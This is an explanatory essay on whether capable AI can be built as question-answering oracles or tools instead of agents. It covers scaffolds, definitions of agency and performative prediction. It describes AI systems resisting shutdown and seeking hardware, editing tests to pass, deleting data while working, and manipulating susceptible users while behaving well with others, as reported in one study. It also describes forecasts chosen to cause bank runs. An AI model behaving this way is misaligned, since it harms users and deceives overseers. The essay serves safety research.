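# Oracle versus agent AI: can capable systems answer questions without acting on their own?

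## The proposal to build AI that only answers questions

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI whose only output is answers to people's questions. An agent chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. In its simplest form, the proposal is to build very capable AI as oracles rather than agents, so that the AI advises and people act. For example, a chemist might ask an oracle which of ten thousand compounds is most likely to shrink a tumour. The oracle would return a ranking, and doctors would choose which compounds to try, run the trials and stop them if patients fell ill. An agent could order the compounds, book the laboratory and start the trial itself.

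The main reason for preferring an oracle is concern about instrumental goals, which are goals worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. Suppose a company gives a very capable agent the goal of proving a difficult theorem. The agent cannot finish the proof if someone switches it off or changes its goal, and more computers would speed up its search. A good plan for proving the theorem may therefore include staying switched on, acquiring hardware and keeping engineers away from the settings, even if the agent has no malice or survival instinct. Goals such as higher sales or a cure for malaria lead to much the same sub-goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an argument of this kind in 2008. The problem matters little for weak systems, which an engineer can stop. It is more worrying for systems that plan better than their supervisors, who may want to use the computers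 for something else or turn the machine off.

An oracle seems to avoid the conflict because it has no project in the world that extra hardware would help, and a person decides what to do with each answer.

### From "oracle" to "tool AI"

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "oracle AI", according to *Oracle AI*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki by pedrochaves, Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala. He argued for the idea in a December 2005 mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, though he said he had no settled opinion. The rival plan at the time was to build an AI that would remake the world according to "humanity's extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. Bostrom thought a bounded task would be easier to specify than this goal. For example, the AI could be told to find the most accurate answer it could in five seconds, using only specified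 circuits and information sources, and print it on ten pages. People could then ask it for cancer drugs, or for advice on how to build a more ambitious AI safely.

Bostrom conceded that whoever held the right to ask an oracle questions would be very powerful, and that someone would have to restrict that right. He was answering a message from Michael Wilson, who had a more awkward objection. Wilson wrote that people who ask an oracle for a plan of action let it optimise the world with them as the intermediary.

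In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described AI that only answers questions as an idea people keep reinventing. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, a charity working on the dangers of advanced AI, objected that a machine needs goals even to decide how to think about a question.

The version that most later writers discuss came from outside that circle. Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, and donors kept asking it about the Singularity Institute. On 10 May 2011 he telephoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and major donor to the institute. Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call. In the transcript and e-mails published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Karnofsky reasoned that a computer able to calculate the results of different actions could report those results instead of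 acting on them. Tallinn answered that the calculation itself would have to be safe, since a machine given a hard enough question might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to answer it.

Karnofsky then wrote the idea out as a two-line program. One line predicts what would follow from a hypothetical action, given a fixed body of data, and the other prints the prediction. Tallinn accepted that such a program might exist but called it unstable, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that repeatedly queries it for the best next step and carries out the answer. Karnofsky compared his program to Google Maps, which does not drive the car, and thought that attaching a master program was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". The two men roughly agreed that a greedy or malicious user could do enormous harm with such a machine even if it never acted by itself.

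A year later Karnofsky made the argument publicly in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012), an essay on why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. Google Maps is again the central example. The software considers several routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings, print the route or ignore it. Karnofsky argued that the software as a whole is not built to maximize any single quantity, so nothing would lead it to trick the driver. He called such software a tool, meaning that it computes and displays options, has no goal of its own and leaves every action to a person.

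Karnofsky's tool differed from an agent in one instruction. Both programs first calculate which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for the user, including the action's likely intermediate results and the next-best options. Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution step wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which he thought was possible for nearly all existing software. He concluded that people should expect advanced AI to take the form of tools by default as well. He complained that Omohundro's argument, like the institute's own papers, assumed that a general AI would have goals.

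Karnofsky also distinguished his tool from the oracle of the earlier literature, which he read as an agent locked in a box. One of his examples was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, which defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. That definition is based on what the system does, while Karnofsky's is based on how it works internally, and a good deal of later confusion comes from switching between the two.

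Yudkowsky replied within the year, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), that a system meant to "just make suggestions" still needs a mathematical specification of what makes one suggestion better than another, and that a careless specification can favour suggestions that mislead the user. He added that most software, from engine controls to trading programs, already acts without human approval. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern later argued, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, that agents would beat tools commercially, because users want results more than advice, and would be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can also choose what to learn from.

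### Prediction, reinforcement learning and scaffolds

All of these people were arguing about software that did not exist. Karnofsky expected that programmers would first have to understand what general intelligence consists of and then write it as an algorithm. He doubted that trial and error would work, because the software seemed to need a perfect simulation of the real world to practise in. Tallinn thought it more likely that early versions of the system would help build later ones. In the following decade, engineers found an easier way to get a general prediction function, by training one on text.

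A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. During training, a program feeds it passages from books, websites and computer code and checks the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log p, using the natural logarithm, so it is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The program then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this across a very large amount of text.

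The penalty keeps falling only if the model captures a lot of what the text is about. For example, a model can predict the last line of a worked calculation much more easily if it can do the calculation. A model with only this training is a predictor, which estimates how likely a continuation is. Its training score never depends on what its output causes, because the right token was already in the text. This is fairly close to Karnofsky's two lines.

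Much of what people write records people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts text well can also continue text written by someone with a plan. Gwern had thought the danger of goal-seeking inside a tool was mostly theoretical until he saw how well GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could imitate agents after training only on prediction.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. The model makes many attempts, a grader scores each one, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the steps in high-scoring attempts more probable and those in low-scoring attempts less so. The grader can be a person comparing two replies, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. The objective is to maximise the expected value of R, the reward for an attempt, whereas prediction training minimises the average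 of −log p over tokens that somebody else wrote.

Rewarding a result leaves open how the model achieves it. A programmer who rewards passing tests hopes for correct code, but the same reward also reinforces editing the tests, if the model ever finds that method. This freedom is also useful, since a model can find methods that are in no textbook. Gwern notes that YouTube's recommendation system moved from predicting the next video to REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A predictor of viewing habits estimates what somebody will watch anyway, while a recommender trained with a reward learns which suggestions increase whatever the company is measuring.

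After either kind of training, a model still only outputs text (or images, or sound) and can't act directly. Acting requires a scaffold, which is ordinary code around the model that feeds it questions, carries out its outputs and returns the results. Suppose a user wants a bug in a program fixed. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of commands it may use, such as opening a file, running the tests or searching the web. The model outputs a command to open a file, and the scaffold opens it, adds the contents to the transcript and sends the longer transcript back. The model then outputs a correction, and the scaffold applies it, runs the tests and adds the error messages to the transcript for another round. This continues until the model outputs a final report.

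Engineers call each of these commands a "tool call", which is confusing because making tool calls stops the system from being a tool in Karnofsky's sense. Each pass through the model is still a question and an answer, but the loop as a whole rewrites files. The loop is in effect Tallinn's master program, though the people who attach it are product engineers at reputable companies.

A scaffold can even start an agent's work without a human question. In Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), William Hu describes agents that run indefinitely and act without direct supervision. Such an agent is inactive most of the time, until an event such as a scheduled task or a signal from another program wakes it. It then does one stretch of work through the same loop as any other agent, saves a record of what happened and becomes inactive again. The surrounding code consists of timers, a memory,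 permissions, an inbox for events and an outbox for delivering work to the user.

### The state of the technology in December 2026

The strongest public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, began as text predictors. Their developers then trained them by reinforcement learning, and customers now often use them inside scaffolds for hours at a time. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it out so that a computer can check every step. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when it launched an earlier version in June, reports that the model's lead over the company's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task.

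OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Carl Franzen reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (2026), at the September launch of GPT-6 Astra, that the model works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications much as a person does. He quotes the company's long-standing aim of "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy here means how far a system proceeds without a person approving its steps, so this goal is close to the opposite of an oracle. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI markets the successor model for customers' "hardest projects" and promotes its better computer use.

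When the same models only answer questions in a chat window, they resemble Karnofsky's tool in one respect. Executing is still separable from calculating, since without a scaffold the model's answer is only displayed on the screen. But Karnofsky also pictured a calculation that programmers had written themselves and whose reasoning a user could inspect. A language model's calculation is spread over billions of parameters that nobody set by hand, and part of its training rewarded results. Removing the scaffold limits what the system can affect but doesn't change how it was trained.

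This is why it helps to separate three questions. The first is whether anyone can build a system that answers very hard questions without pursuing goals. Yudkowsky's 2008 reply implies that nobody can, while Karnofsky's two-line program implies that it is possible. Both sides can now also cite the success of text prediction.

Such a system could still be unsafe. Even an oracle with no goals could give a terrorist a correct answer, or publish a forecast that comes true only because people believe it.

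Developers would also have to stick with the oracle design. A safe oracle does little good if its owner adds a scaffold the following month, or if a competitor sells an agent and takes the customers. In 2011, Tallinn suggested to Karnofsky that rival groups would be under great pressure to cut the time their machines spent waiting for the next human instruction. Karnofsky agreed about the pressure but did not think it very relevant, because he expected the first reckless owner of such a machine to win outright before any long rivalry could develop. A rivalry did develop, in which Anthropic and OpenAI both sell agents.

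## What separates an oracle, a tool and an agent

Some writers classify AI systems by what a system outputs, some by how it works inside, and some by how much a person supervises it, so one system can count as an oracle, a tool and an agent at the same time.

### Bostrom's four types

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AI into four types. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarises them in *Superintelligence 15* (2014). An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. The fourth type, the tool, is a system "not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour", according to a reader who quotes Bostrom's definition in the group's next session, *Superintelligence 16* (2014).

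For example, an oracle asked how to rid a region of malaria would describe a programme of spraying and vaccination. A genie told to get rid of malaria would run the programme and stop. A sovereign in charge of public health might choose to tackle malaria unprompted, then go on to tuberculosis. Grace points out that even an AI with an ordinary office job would be a sovereign.

The tool fits awkwardly into this list because it is defined by how it is designed, while the other three are defined by what they do. Bostrom accepts that an oracle could be a tool without goals, or a rational agent that can act only by answering. Grace suggests replacing the list with two scales, goal-directedness and oversight. Goal-directedness is how far a system's behaviour is organised around bringing about particular outcomes, and oversight is how much ongoing say people have in what the system does. People usually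 oversee tools closely, but Grace can imagine "autonomous tools", such as a program that reads scientific papers all day and writes popular science books without trying to achieve anything by it.

Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, classifies oracles as a kind of genie. On that view, an oracle pursues the goal of answering the question safely.

Bostrom also thought that each type could more or less emulate the others. A genie told to answer questions behaves as an oracle, and people can build what an oracle describes. The types therefore differ less in what they can ultimately achieve than in how people hope to control them.

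### Displaying a plan and executing it

In a 2012 essay, Karnofsky distinguishes a tool, which displays the best action it has calculated, from an agent, which executes that action. A forum user reposted this argument separately as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

Karnofsky argued that a tool differs from both kinds of oracle he had come across. The first is a hostile AI with an explicit utility function (a numerical measure of how well an outcome satisfies its goals), which people try to control by confining it. In the second, programmers have designed the utility function so carefully that the oracle "wishes" to answer helpfully, which he thought was probably as hard as making an AI benevolent in general. A tool in his sense has no utility function, so there is nothing to confine or make benevolent, though it might still misinterpret a question and rank the wrong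 option first.

Tallinn doubted that programs without goals could be separated so neatly from the rest. In his e-mails in Karnofsky and Tallinn, he wrote that an oracle may have the implicit goal of maximising the probability that its answer is true, and that nearly every AI system contains sub-functions that explicitly maximise something. A reader in *Superintelligence 16* similarly described Google Maps as having the goal of arranging the pixels on a screen to show the shortest route, and added that the program is "hugely 'indifferent'" to everything else in the world. If a goal can be that narrow, having one is not much of a danger, and it is more useful to ask which parts of the world the program's score depends on.

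A commenter under the repost of Karnofsky's argument found an ambiguity that makes this question more precise. Let V be whatever the user wants more of, such as years of healthy life. A program could choose the plan a that maximises

E[V | do(people carry out a)],

or the message m that maximises

E[V | do(the program displays m)].

Here E is the expected value, and "do" means that we suppose somebody makes the event happen. Suppose one drug works best but causes nausea, and the patient tends to give up on unpleasant treatments. A program using the first formula recommends this drug and lists nausea among its effects. A program using the second might recommend a weaker drug that the patient will take, or recommend the better drug without mentioning the nausea. Both programs only display text, but only the first is the kind of tool Karnofsky had in mind. The forum discussion *What exactly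 is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent", if we taboo the words?* makes a similar point about design, that a tool tends to optimise the answer separately from how it presents it.

Armstrong (2012), in *Tools versus agents*, replied that most of the problem lies in presenting the plan to the user. A real plan for ending a disease would consist of thousands of e-mails, grants and computer commands, which no user could judge without a summary. Somebody has to specify what makes a summary good, and Armstrong argued that a mistake there could be as bad as a mistake in an agent's goal. This objection to Karnofsky's tool is serious for very complicated plans, but weaker for drug rankings or driving routes, where users can check the result themselves.

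### Rival accounts of agency

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, treats agency as a matter of degree. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, rest it on three pillars:

- Affordances are the ways in which a system can affect the world.
- Goal-directedness is the degree to which its behaviour is organised around outcomes.
- Intelligence covers its knowledge and its ability to reason.

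Bengio and colleagues' example of a being with no affordances is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. Many people with the condition can still move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking, which shows how much a person can communicate through very limited movement. Bengio and colleagues say that an AI shut inside an isolated computer also has some affordances, because it interacts with its operators. An oracle therefore always has some affordances, though few. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, is meant to be intelligent without having goals.

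An account from researchers mostly at DeepMind offers an experimental test instead. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its probability of getting the cheese is

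pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.

If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30. In general, right is the better choice whenever (2p − 1)(2q − 1) is positive.

Now the experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn this over many trials. If the mouse switches to going left, its behaviour depends on what its actions achieve, so it counts as an agent. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. The experimenter can also find out what the mouse is after by making its movement no longer affect whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

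By this test, a thermostat isn't an agent, but the thermostat and its design process together are. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was cold, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the finished system is frozen and generally doesn't. Today's language models are harder to classify, since a frozen model can often change its plan when a user describes the new situation in the prompt.

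The test also depends on how the experimenter draws the causal model. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that Kenton and colleagues never define which variables count as "mechanisms", meaning the rules, such as p and q, that govern the other variables. The same model contains an agent only if the experimenter draws the mechanisms as separate variables.

In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) turn the causal definition into a graded one. They say a system has "functional agency" if it can act towards an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They exclude thermostats and rank humans highest. Functional agency is autonomy in means, as when a program chooses how to fix a bug that its user reported. They treat autonomy in ends, such as choosing what to work on, as a stronger condition.

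Bengio and colleagues count intelligence as part of agency, but Boddy and Joseph at Harvard want to measure the two separately. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions of agency. Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and decision-making habits across tasks. Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking people for clarification. Goal persistence is how well it keeps pursuing a goal by trying other approaches when the first fails. Separating agency from intelligence is useful because an ordinary test of task completion cannot distinguish a system that lacks the skill from one that gives up easily. Boddy and Joseph hope to measure and adjust all three dimensions through a language model's internal activity, but have not yet tested the idea.

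Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that any such measurement can be independent of the observer's choices. On their account, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to reach that goal. They argue that an observer has to make a choice before applying any of these four conditions, and they call the full set of choices a reference frame. For example, even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees fits the description "has the goal of 20 degrees". Similarly, if the reward is zero for every outcome, every action is equally good, so any behaviour maximises that reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot show which goal a system has, or whether it has one.

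Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which seems too strong when the purpose is safety. An engineer who wants to know whether a chatbot could empty a bank account has to count the bank connection as part of the system. Still, their argument explains why people can agree on every fact about a machine but disagree about whether it is an agent.

### Six hard cases

The table applies the main definitions to the same six systems. Karnofsky discussed Google Maps and a chess program, and Kenton and colleagues discussed the thermostat. The other entries extend the definitions to cases their authors did not classify.

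| System | Does it only answer? | Is it Karnofsky's tool? | Affordances, goal-directedness, intelligence | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? | Rigidity, independence, persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it switches a heater | No, it executes | One switch; one fixed target; almost no intelligence | Not alone, but yes together with its designers | Rigid and independent, but has no second strategy |
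| Google Maps | Yes | Yes | A screen; route-finding only; narrow | Yes if the roads change, no if drivers react differently | Rigid scoring, little independence or persistence |
| Chess program that only recommends moves | Yes | Yes | A screen; strong within the game; superhuman but narrow | Yes if someone enters new rules, no if the player reacts differently | Rigid scoring, little independence, persistent within one search |
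| Chatbot | Yes | Partly: it displays answers, but users cannot inspect the calculation | Text for many users; disputed; broad | Its training does, and the finished model does in part | Varies in rigidity, little independence, persistent within a conversation |
| Research assistant that searches the web for an hour | Only if web requests don't count as actions | Only if its searches come from a fixed, safe set | Web requests and text; aimed at one question; broad | Yes, it tries new searches when others fail | Independent and persistent for an hour |
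| Adviser whose every recommendation people follow | Yes | Depends on how it scores its advice | Everything its followers can do; varies; high | Depends on whether its advice changes with their reactions | Highly independent in practice |

Google Maps, Karnofsky's standard example of a tool, passes half of the causal test for agency. If a bridge closes and the map data include the closure, the program shows another route. But if drivers began doing the opposite of what the screen showed, a program that chose its displays to shorten journeys would show the slow road so that drivers took the fast one. Google Maps, as Karnofsky describes it, would keep showing the fast road, because its output depends on what would happen if someone drove the route, not on the effect of displaying it.

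That could change without the screen looking any different. A reader in *Superintelligence 16* imagines a later version that sends drivers along different routes to prevent traffic jams and tracks their phones to learn which routes they take. The program's score would then depend on how drivers respond to the display, so it could raise its score by finding displays that drivers obey.

The chess program has a similar variant. An ordinary one recommends the strongest move. One that accounted for a weak player's mistakes might recommend a duller move that the player can follow up correctly. It would probably win more games for its user, and it would be closer to an agent, because it chooses advice for its effect.

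If a government carries out every recommendation its AI adviser makes, the adviser can do through the government what the government can do, and there is almost no difference between displaying a plan and executing it. Human execution still rules out some plans. Armstrong gives the example of a plan to kill a list of people one after another, which an agent could carry out but human followers would abandon after the first deaths. This protection depends on followers noticing that something is wrong while they can still stop.

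### Oracles that act while finding an answer

The research assistant is the hardest of the six to classify, because its final output is only a report. Wang (2026), in *Computing with Agentic Oracles*, formally describes such systems. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that another program queries. Wang calls an oracle stationary if it draws its response r from a probability distribution that depends only on the query q. An agentic oracle draws both a response r and a new hidden state h′ from a distribution that depends on the query, its current hidden state h and the state e of some environment, such as a folder of files. The querying program receives only r.

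Suppose a company asks such a system why its software crashes and gets a one-paragraph answer. To find that answer, the system may have opened files and read documentation, or it may have edited the code, restarted a server and deleted a folder that held the only copy of some data. Wang uses the term "goal loss" for an action that puts the goal out of reach unless the system can undo the action. Another query is usually enough to make up for a wrong answer from a stationary oracle, but more queries will not restore the deleted folder.

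Wang's category is broad enough to include a program that looks up a single web page, because either autonomous pursuit of a goal or access to an environment makes an oracle agentic. For safety, the kind of access matters more than whether we call the system agentic. A system with read-only access cannot delete the folder, but reading can still be harmful because a web request also sends information to whoever runs the website.

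Karnofsky anticipated part of this problem. He allowed that a tool might have a small, predetermined set of safe actions for collecting data, such as Google queries. Otherwise, he said, it should explain what data it needs and let people collect it. People could then drop individual checks once experience showed that the steps were safe. A research assistant that can only run searches arguably fits this description, but one that can fill in forms or run its own code on the internet does not.

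### Four properties and their dangers

Oracles, tools and agents differ in four properties: what the system outputs, how its developers trained it, whether it searches over plans, and whether it keeps goals over time. Any of these can change while the others stay the same, and each matters for a different danger.

The type of output a system produces mostly affects its risk of causing direct damage. The same chess search algorithm can display a move on a screen or drive a robot arm, and only the arm can knock over a glass. "Output" must include everything that leaves the system while it works, not just the final answer. Restricting output to text does little to prevent misuse, because text can include correct instructions for making a weapon.

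How a system is trained matters most for manipulation. Kenton and colleagues examine a proposal for a recommender that selects content to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, rather than actual clicks. This was meant to remove any incentive to change people's opinions. But developers commonly build the user model from past clicks. In that case, if people had reacted differently to the content, the predictions would have been different, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the system would then be influencing people in a goal-directed way, although it only makes suggestions. Looking at its outputs would not reveal this.

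A system can learn from results without searching over plans. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that compares many lines of play before moving with a neural network that proposes a move instantly. They call the network's planning implicit because training has built the useful patterns into its parameters. Explicit search contributes most to the danger of unforeseen methods, since the more plans a program compares, the more likely the best-scoring one is something its users never thought to rule out. But programmers can record which plans an explicit search considered and why it rejected them, which is hard to do with a network that answers in one step.

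Keeping goals over time matters most for whether a system resists human control. A system gains little from hiding its intentions or preventing a shutdown next week if it will have no goal next week. A thermostat keeps one target for decades, but it cannot search for ways to protect that target. A commenter under Armstrong's post proposed the opposite combination, a machine that searches hard but carries nothing over to the next problem. It would receive some axioms and a statement, try to prove or disprove the statement as fast as possible, and then return to its initial state.

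Resetting a system does not remove the danger completely. Extra computers would be useful even within a single hour of work, and in Tallinn's example, one sufficiently hard question is enough to make a machine turn the planet into computing hardware. A goal can also be stored outside the model. A chatbot that remembers nothing between conversations can still pursue a project for months if its scaffold saves its notes and feeds them back to it later.

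## How a question-answerer can gain from influencing its users

People usually ask questions because they plan to act on the answers, so most answers have some effect on the world. This weakens the premise behind much of the case for oracles, that a system that only answers questions cannot steer events. The danger depends on whether an answer's effect feeds back into the score that the system or its training uses to select answers. If it does, an answer can score better by changing what users do.

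### Scoring a suggestion

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky examined the step in Karnofsky's program that reports the best action to the user. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, its full reason is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might likewise recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no biologist could confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. After accepting a dozen such answers without being able to check them, users would ask for plans they could understand. The programmer would then have to define a good explanation, and the program would search for the explanation that best fit the definition.

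Yudkowsky took an example of how this could go wrong from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The oracle answers that there is no way, that the patient will die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. The patient gives up hope and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost and makes the forecast correct.

Changing the score replaces one failure with another. A program that maximises the accuracy of the patient's beliefs could give this same answer, because the patient expected to die soon and did. A program that maximises the patient's health might frighten the patient into taking the pills with a false claim. One that maximises happiness has a reason to talk the patient into taking drugs. Yudkowsky argued that a phrase like "just make suggestions" does not specify what the program should maximise, but he did not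 claim that any particular failure was certain.

The example does not apply to Karnofsky's design if the program scores plans by what they would achieve and then displays the highest-scoring one in a fixed format. Armstrong's objection about summaries still applies to plans too long to display in full.

Training can produce manipulation that nobody explicitly specified. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models to win approval, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a developer who read a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good behaviour. Because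 the users were simulated, the experiment doesn't establish how many real people would be susceptible.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Even a plain forecast, which looks safer than advice because events settle whether it was right, can change the outcome if people act on it. If their actions make it come true, it is a self-fulfilling prediction. Machine-learning researchers use the broader term *performative prediction* for any case in which a prediction affects what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, credits Perdomo and colleagues with bringing the idea to predictive models. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), the effect occurs whenever a model's predictions concern people.

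A low credit score can fulfil itself by making borrowing more expensive, which makes the borrower more likely to become insolvent, as a complaint quoted in *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* points out. A forecast can also defeat itself. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that leads governments to impose social distancing, which keeps infections low. *Capital Markets and Oracles* (Levmore, 2026) considers both possibilities for a recognised oracle with a large influence on financial markets.

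All of this can happen, and answers can do harm, even if the forecaster gains nothing. For example, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that in a broad class of games, public advice good enough for a defender to always play optimally also lets the attacker play optimally. An oracle is more worrying if it gets a better score by changing the outcome.

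Consider a trusted oracle that publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. If it announces 0.10, depositors stay calm and the bank fails with probability 0.10. If it announces 0.99, they rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with probability 0.99. Both forecasts are accurate. Now score them by squared error, counting failure as 1 and survival as 0. The expected errors are

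0.10 × (1 − 0.10)² + 0.90 × (0 − 0.10)² = 0.09

for the first announcement and

0.99 × (1 − 0.99)² + 0.01 × (0 − 0.99)² = 0.0099

for the second. An oracle that minimises its expected error will therefore announce 0.99 and bring down the bank. It never states a false probability, and anyone who checked its record would find it excellent.

This result is surprising because squared error is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster normally gets the best expected score by reporting the true probability. If the bank fails with probability q whatever anyone announces, the expected squared error of a forecast p is

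(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures the forecaster's error, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast doesn't affect q, the forecaster can't change the second term, so the best report is p = q. Once q depends on p, the forecaster can also shrink the second term by announcing a forecast that makes the outcome nearly certain.

Other proper scoring rules have the same weakness. Under the logarithmic penalty used in language-model training, the expected penalty is 0.33 for the calm forecast and 0.056 for the crash. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, notes that every strictly proper rule gives better expected scores when the outcome is closer to certain. A forecaster can therefore gain by making the outcome more predictable, which doesn't require a disaster. If announcing 0.01 reassured depositors enough that the bank failed with probability 0.01,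 that forecast would score as well as 0.99. But predictable outcomes are often bad, and Hudson's extreme example is that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

The best-scoring forecast is often not even accurate. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe a newspaper's AI that forecasts bank runs. In their example, a forecast p leads to an actual probability of

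f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate once announced, because one of the brackets is then zero and f(p) = p. These values are called fixed points. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 both have an expected squared error of 0.09. But announcing that a run is certain raises its actual probability to 0.946, and the expected squared error is then only 0.054. An oracle scored this way would cause the run and overstate its probability.

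Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. In their simulations of 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes, the announced probabilities differed from the resulting ones by an average distance of 0.10. For yes-or-no questions, they can design a proper scoring rule whose best forecast is arbitrarily close to accurate, but the stakes become very uneven. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near a probability of two thirds and a few cents near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee such accuracy. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation on yes-or-no questions, and constructed a simple class of other rules that avoids it.

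### Where the incentive comes from

A language model trained only to predict old text gains nothing from changing the world, so it isn't obvious that a real predictor would act on the incentive in the bank example. Hudson lists several ways it might. The system could search over possible forecasts and choose the one with the best expected score, either because programmers built it to or because it learned to during training. A model that learned from historical data could also generalise badly to a setting where its forecasts affect outcomes. Selection among whole systems can also favour those that influence outcomes, even if no single training step does.

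Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study selection effects of this kind. Their example is a content recommender that developers judge by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its users, or by changing them into people whose clicks are easier to predict. They call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it did not exist, and warn that a change in the training method can reveal it. One such method, population-based training, runs several copies of a model and replaces the weaker ones with copies of the stronger. A copy whose recommendations happen to make users more predictable will do better in later rounds, so it is more likely to be copied.

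It is harder to judge how far a predictor would go. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* warns about a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market, and adds that attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if the forecast does not come true. According to *Predicting perverse donors*, truly exotic outcomes are a risk only if strange predictions are more self-confirming than ordinary ones and the system explores well enough to find them. The bank example barely depends on either condition, since bank runs are familiar and a forecaster could learn about them from any economic history.

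### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and cares only about its reward, and at least one possible answer would manipulate people into giving it the maximum reward. The paper proposes two designs that should be safe even under these assumptions.

The counterfactual oracle earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer. Someone asks it about a measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and it produces an answer o. With some small probability, an event E called an erasure then occurs. In that case people never see the answer. An automatic system waits three months, compares o with the actual price and pays out a score S(F, o). If no erasure occurs, the oracle's episode ends with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.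 The reward is therefore

R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise.

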